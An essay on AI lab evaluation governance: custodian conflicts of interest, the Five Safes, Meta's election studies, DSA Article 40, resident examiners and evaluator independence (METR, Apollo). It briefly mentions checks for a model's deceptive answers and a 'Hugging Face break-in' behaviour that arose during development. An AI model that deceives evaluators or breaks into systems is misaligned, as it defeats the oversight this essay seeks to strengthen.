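Like AI labs, statistical agencies have a stake in whom they admit. The US Census Bureau admits researchers only if their work benefits the Bureau, and a statistical office may be reluctant to help someone prove that it published a wrong figure. But most projects in a data centre are about wages, trade or health, so the agency has little to lose from the findings.

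A lab can have an enormous amount of money at stake in a review of its claims. SE Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business. If a critical report lowered the value of such a company by 0.1%, its owners would lose $1 billion. Timing can raise the stakes further. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calls METR's November report on Anthropic a "pre-IPO assessment" because it came out before the company's planned sale of shares to the public.

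A lab can also benefit from bad news, since it would rather hear about a flaw from reviewers than from a customer, and many of its staff may sincerely want outside scrutiny. But staff who control access would still be deciding how much evidence against their employer other people can see, and most professions don't rely on sincerity to manage that kind of conflict of interest.

### What the law requires

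The legal rules on accreditation and secrecy only partly limit an agency's discretion over research. British law permits public authorities to share records with researchers but doesn't require them to, so an economist has no general right to a dataset.

A lab has even more freedom, because outside reviews are mostly voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to bring in its four assessors. Apollo Research (2026) lists several laws that depend partly on credible safety claims, including the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It warns that without deeper access to models, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify those claims. These laws put duties on labs but don't give outside researchers a general right to inspect a lab's experiments.

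All three reasons for trusting a data centre's custodian are much weaker for a lab. A lab keeps secrets mainly for its own benefit, has a large stake in the findings, and can usually refuse a review without breaking any law.

### Academic criticism of the Five Safes

Some critics think the Five Safes framework trusts custodians too much even in government. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts wrote *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) when Australia was preparing to put the framework into national law. They object that it has no objective standard for what counts as safe, so a custodian can declare a file "safe data" even though someone could easily identify the people in it. The framework also gives no preference to strong technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds noise to put a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about one person.

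Culnane and colleagues add that custodians tend to assess risk once, even though it changes over time. A file that looks anonymous today may stop being anonymous when someone publishes another dataset to compare it with. People change too, and some carefully vetted intelligence staff have later betrayed their agencies.

Culnane and colleagues also reject the idea that strong controls can make up for weak ones. Supporters compare the five safes to a graphic equaliser, on which a sound engineer turns one slider up and another down, but Culnane and colleagues compare them to a house of cards. For example, a remote system may block downloads, but a dishonest user can record the screen and extract the data from the images. The custodian thinks that honest people and a secure setting are two separate protections, but the setting is secure only if the people are honest.

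Green and Ritchie call part of this criticism a straw man, because it treats "safe" as an absolute standard and then shows that nobody can meet it. They agree that the five controls depend on one another. For example, training affects how well a computer system's controls work, and the system affects how many mistakes people make. They also defend the lack of numerical scores. A precise score would look more reliable than it was, because nobody can measure in advance the public value of most projects or the chance that an approved user will sell market-sensitive information, and estimates of a dataset's risk depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants.

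Bailie and Gong say that most critics attack the guidelines for applying the Five Safes framework and overlook its more useful part, the theory that disclosure risk has five sources. They concede that the framework has no benchmarks. They suggest using it to ask whether a release of information fits social norms, which custodians could learn through surveys and interviews. Differential privacy is more rigorous, but it covers only parts of the data and the outputs, and a custodian can't use it to judge whether a project has a good purpose.

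These replies deal well with the complaint that no arrangement is perfectly safe, but less well with the paper's point that the framework leaves organisations to regulate themselves even when they are under pressure to neglect good practice. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority oversees accreditation, so a custodian doesn't judge everything alone. A lab that adopted the Five Safes alone would have no such overseer. Culnane and colleagues worry that governments will share too much, whereas a lab is more likely to share too little with its critics.

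The house of cards describes that danger well, because one conflict of interest would affect all five decisions. Suppose the lab's staff act in good faith but give their employer the benefit of the doubt each time. They define the project a little too narrowly, which excludes 20% of the unfavourable evidence. Their choices of reviewers, working conditions, log samples and redactions each remove 20% of what is left. The public would see only about a third of the unfavourable evidence (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), although no single decision looked outrageous.

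### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta let 17 academics work with its own researchers to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The academics insisted beforehand on publishing whatever they found without interference, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay them. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, independently observed the whole process. The first four papers appeared on 27 July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

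These terms were better than those many AI evaluators get. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that Wagner found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interviewer quotes Wagner's conclusion in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the arrangement was "independence by permission" and future collaborations should not copy it.

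His reason was that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as quoted on the University of Wisconsin-Madison's website. The academics could publish their findings freely, but Meta had influenced which questions they studied. It could also refuse access to the next group that asked. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that people involved in the project gave the same warning.

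Meta also had a stake in the results, since a company can benefit from research without altering it. The early papers found that changing people's feeds or removing reshared posts did not reduce political polarisation during the election. Free Press (2023), an American campaign group, complained that Meta had "seized on these limited studies" to argue that there was little evidence that its platforms' key features alone caused harmful polarisation.

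In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues raised a more basic problem with one of the studies. It had compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed that showed the newest posts first, but Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by at least 24% after the changes, so the "usual" feed in the study may have shown less untrustworthy news than normal.

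Suppose both feeds would normally show a user 100 untrustworthy posts. If emergency measures cut that to 76 in the ranked feed, the experiment would suggest that ranking protects people from misinformation, even though it normally makes no difference. Meta had publicly announced emergency measures, and the study's researchers stood by their findings. The letter doesn't show that Meta was trying to influence the study. But a company that runs the system under study can change the result without altering the researchers' data.

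The same thing could happen during a review of an AI lab. If the lab switched on a new filter for deceptive answers halfway through, reviewers watching the model in daily use might attribute the filter's effect to the training method. The agreement should therefore require the lab to tell reviewers about every change to the models, instructions, filters and scoring during the review. Frozen copies of both models would protect the main test from such changes, but not observations of live use.

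*The 2020 election on Facebook*, from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, argues that researchers need regular access to platform data "without an elaborately negotiated invitation". It also calls for opening access to more kinds of researchers, including people outside the United States and outside elite universities.

### Giving the decision to someone else

There are several ways to take control of access away from a lab, and existing institutions offer a partial model for each.

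| Arrangement | Who would control access | What the lab could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | Outside researchers, with some official members | Refuse to supply the material, unless a law requires it |
| Vetting by a regulator | A public authority | Object and propose an alternative |
| Third-party custodian | An organisation that holds copies of the records | Influence what goes into the collection |
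| Resident examiners | A government agency | Challenge the agency's decisions, for example in court |

An independent panel would be the easiest to set up, because labs could agree to one without a new law. A panel like the UK's could approve the check on deceptive answers even if the lab didn't want it. But the UK's panel can't force the owner of a dataset to share it, and a voluntary panel couldn't force a lab to give access either. Its main power would be to make a refusal embarrassing, since the public would know that independent experts had considered the request reasonable.

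The panel would need people who understand AI development, and many of them work for labs. Bak-Coleman describes a rule that two American heart associations use when they write medical guidelines. Under this rule, panel members with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Lab employees could advise an AI panel on the same terms.

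Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides whether researchers can get non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks these services pose to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a request, which the platform is legally required to answer.

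The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, so the platform can cite a trade secret to negotiate how researchers get access, but it can't block access on its own.

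Under a similar law for AI labs, reviewers could request the logs of all 4,000 of a lab's training experiments. The lab might object that the logs reveal its best training setting and offer copies that replace the setting's name with a code. The reviewers could reply that they can't judge the method without the name. The regulator might then let two reviewers read the originals in a secure room and give everyone else the coded copies.

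This would be a big improvement on asking the lab for permission, but the regulator would need staff who could tell a real trade secret from an excuse. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under Article 40's detailed rules only since October 2025, and social media posts are easier to hand over than a working AI model. Governments also have their own interests, because they buy AI systems and some want their country's labs to beat foreign ones.

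**A third-party custodian** would hold the evidence itself. The closest existing example leaves most of the control with the lab. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini model inside a secure enclave. Both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights entered the enclave. Google never saw the questions, AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. But Google owned the enclave, AVERI gave Google its report in confidence, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

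A custodian independent of the lab would receive copies of the code, test and logs on the day the lab published its claim. The lab then couldn't delete the discarded runs or end the review by closing the reviewers' accounts. Other researchers could apply to the custodian for access years later, as they do for census records.

The obvious objection is that a custodian holding the secrets of five labs would be a very attractive target for thieves. The custodian could reduce this risk by leaving the weights at the lab and keeping only their digital fingerprint. The lab might also deposit incomplete logs, so the custodian should collect the scoring program's records automatically while the experiments run. Few labs are likely to accept all this voluntarily.

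SE Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators have a precedent in **resident bank examiners**, the supervisors who work inside some banks. The daily work may well be similar, since both sit among the staff, read internal documents and ask questions, but their powers are very different. US law lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't send them away. Their agency can order the bank to stop unsafe practices, fine it and remove its executives.

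The law also protects examiners' independence. National banks must pay fees to their main regulator and can't withhold them because of a harsh report. Senior examiners must generally wait a year after leaving their agency before they work for a bank they were responsible for.

Bank supervision has its own weaknesses. Examiners' reports are normally secret, whereas METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic. Supervisors can also fail to use their powers in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

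The best arrangement for AI labs would probably combine legal powers with the right to publish. A regulator could have the power to enter a lab and demand records, and could appoint specialists such as METR or Apollo Research to examine them. These specialists would get their access from the regulator rather than the company. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf.

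### How independent the evaluators are

Taking control of access away from a lab would achieve little if the reviewers depended on the lab in other ways. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The letter asks labs to use evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings.

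METR takes no cash from the labs it assesses, but SE Gyges objects that its free use of their models is worth millions of dollars. SE Gyges also traces some of METR's other funding to investors in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme.

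In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees this pattern across the field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a similar network of charities funded their evaluators.

These links could allow influence, but they don't show that it changed any finding. A donor two steps away has much less control than a paying client. Some donors may also care more about the dangers of AI than about the value of their shares, and would welcome a critical report. But the test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, whatever anyone's motives. Such trust matters a great deal when a company has redacted evidence and readers have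 to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

Social ties, like those METR has disclosed between its staff and lab employees, are harder to regulate. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. A similar rule would be sensible for the reviewers who write the conclusions. But extending it to every friendship could exclude many qualified reviewers, because the field is small and many of them have worked together.

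Employment ties between reviewers and labs may be the most practical problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for independence includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the lab or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman notes that this question does not cover people who have just left a lab or are about to join one. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "no". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to as evidence. But even with disclosure, a reviewer who hopes to be hired by the lab has an obvious reason to be polite.

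The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators could adopt the same period for past jobs and consulting, and could remove anyone who starts job talks with a lab from that lab's review. They should also check for ties to competitors. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. The forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

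### When a lab can end the review

SE Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because of the ties between them and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's staff know this, which gives them a reason not to annoy the company. The difference in size is another problem, since METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. SE Gyges would prefer an auditor with enforceable powers.

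Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It says evaluators need to work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to see such behaviour. It adds that an outsider can study sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes a lab's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Evaluators can also specialise in detecting deceptive models and use that expertise at several labs, but only if outside reviews become normal practice.

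Apollo Research and SE Gyges are both largely right, because they answer different questions. Apollo explains why evaluators need to be inside a lab, and SE Gyges explains why that doesn't give them power over it. Apollo would gain work if more labs hired embedded evaluators, but it doesn't claim that access is enough. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

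SE Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced that it would not be able to veto METR's assessments. Evaluators have gained a lot since their first projects. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR did that work under secrecy agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. By November 2026, METR could publicly correct the impression Anthropic had given of its own research speed. Embedded evaluation is therefore useful even without legal powers, but the company still decides whether the evaluation continues.

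A lab that wanted less scrutiny would more likely restrict an evaluator quietly than expel it, because expulsion would attract attention. The lab could answer questions more slowly, decline individual requests or narrow the next agreement. Apollo has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. An evaluator that works with only one lab is especially vulnerable, because the lab could respond to a critical report by ending all its access. If the evaluator worked equally with five labs, any one of them could take away only a fifth of its access, but it would have more chances to accidentally pass know-how between competitors.

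A lab would find it harder to end reviewers' access if a contract listed the only grounds for doing so. The contract could also let reviewers publish a final report and, unless they were suspected of a leak, keep their access for 60 days after the lab decided to end it. The lab could still break the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

Under US stock-market rules, a listed company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over its accounts. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's description. AI labs could promise to follow the same procedure when they part with an evaluator, and a law could later require it.
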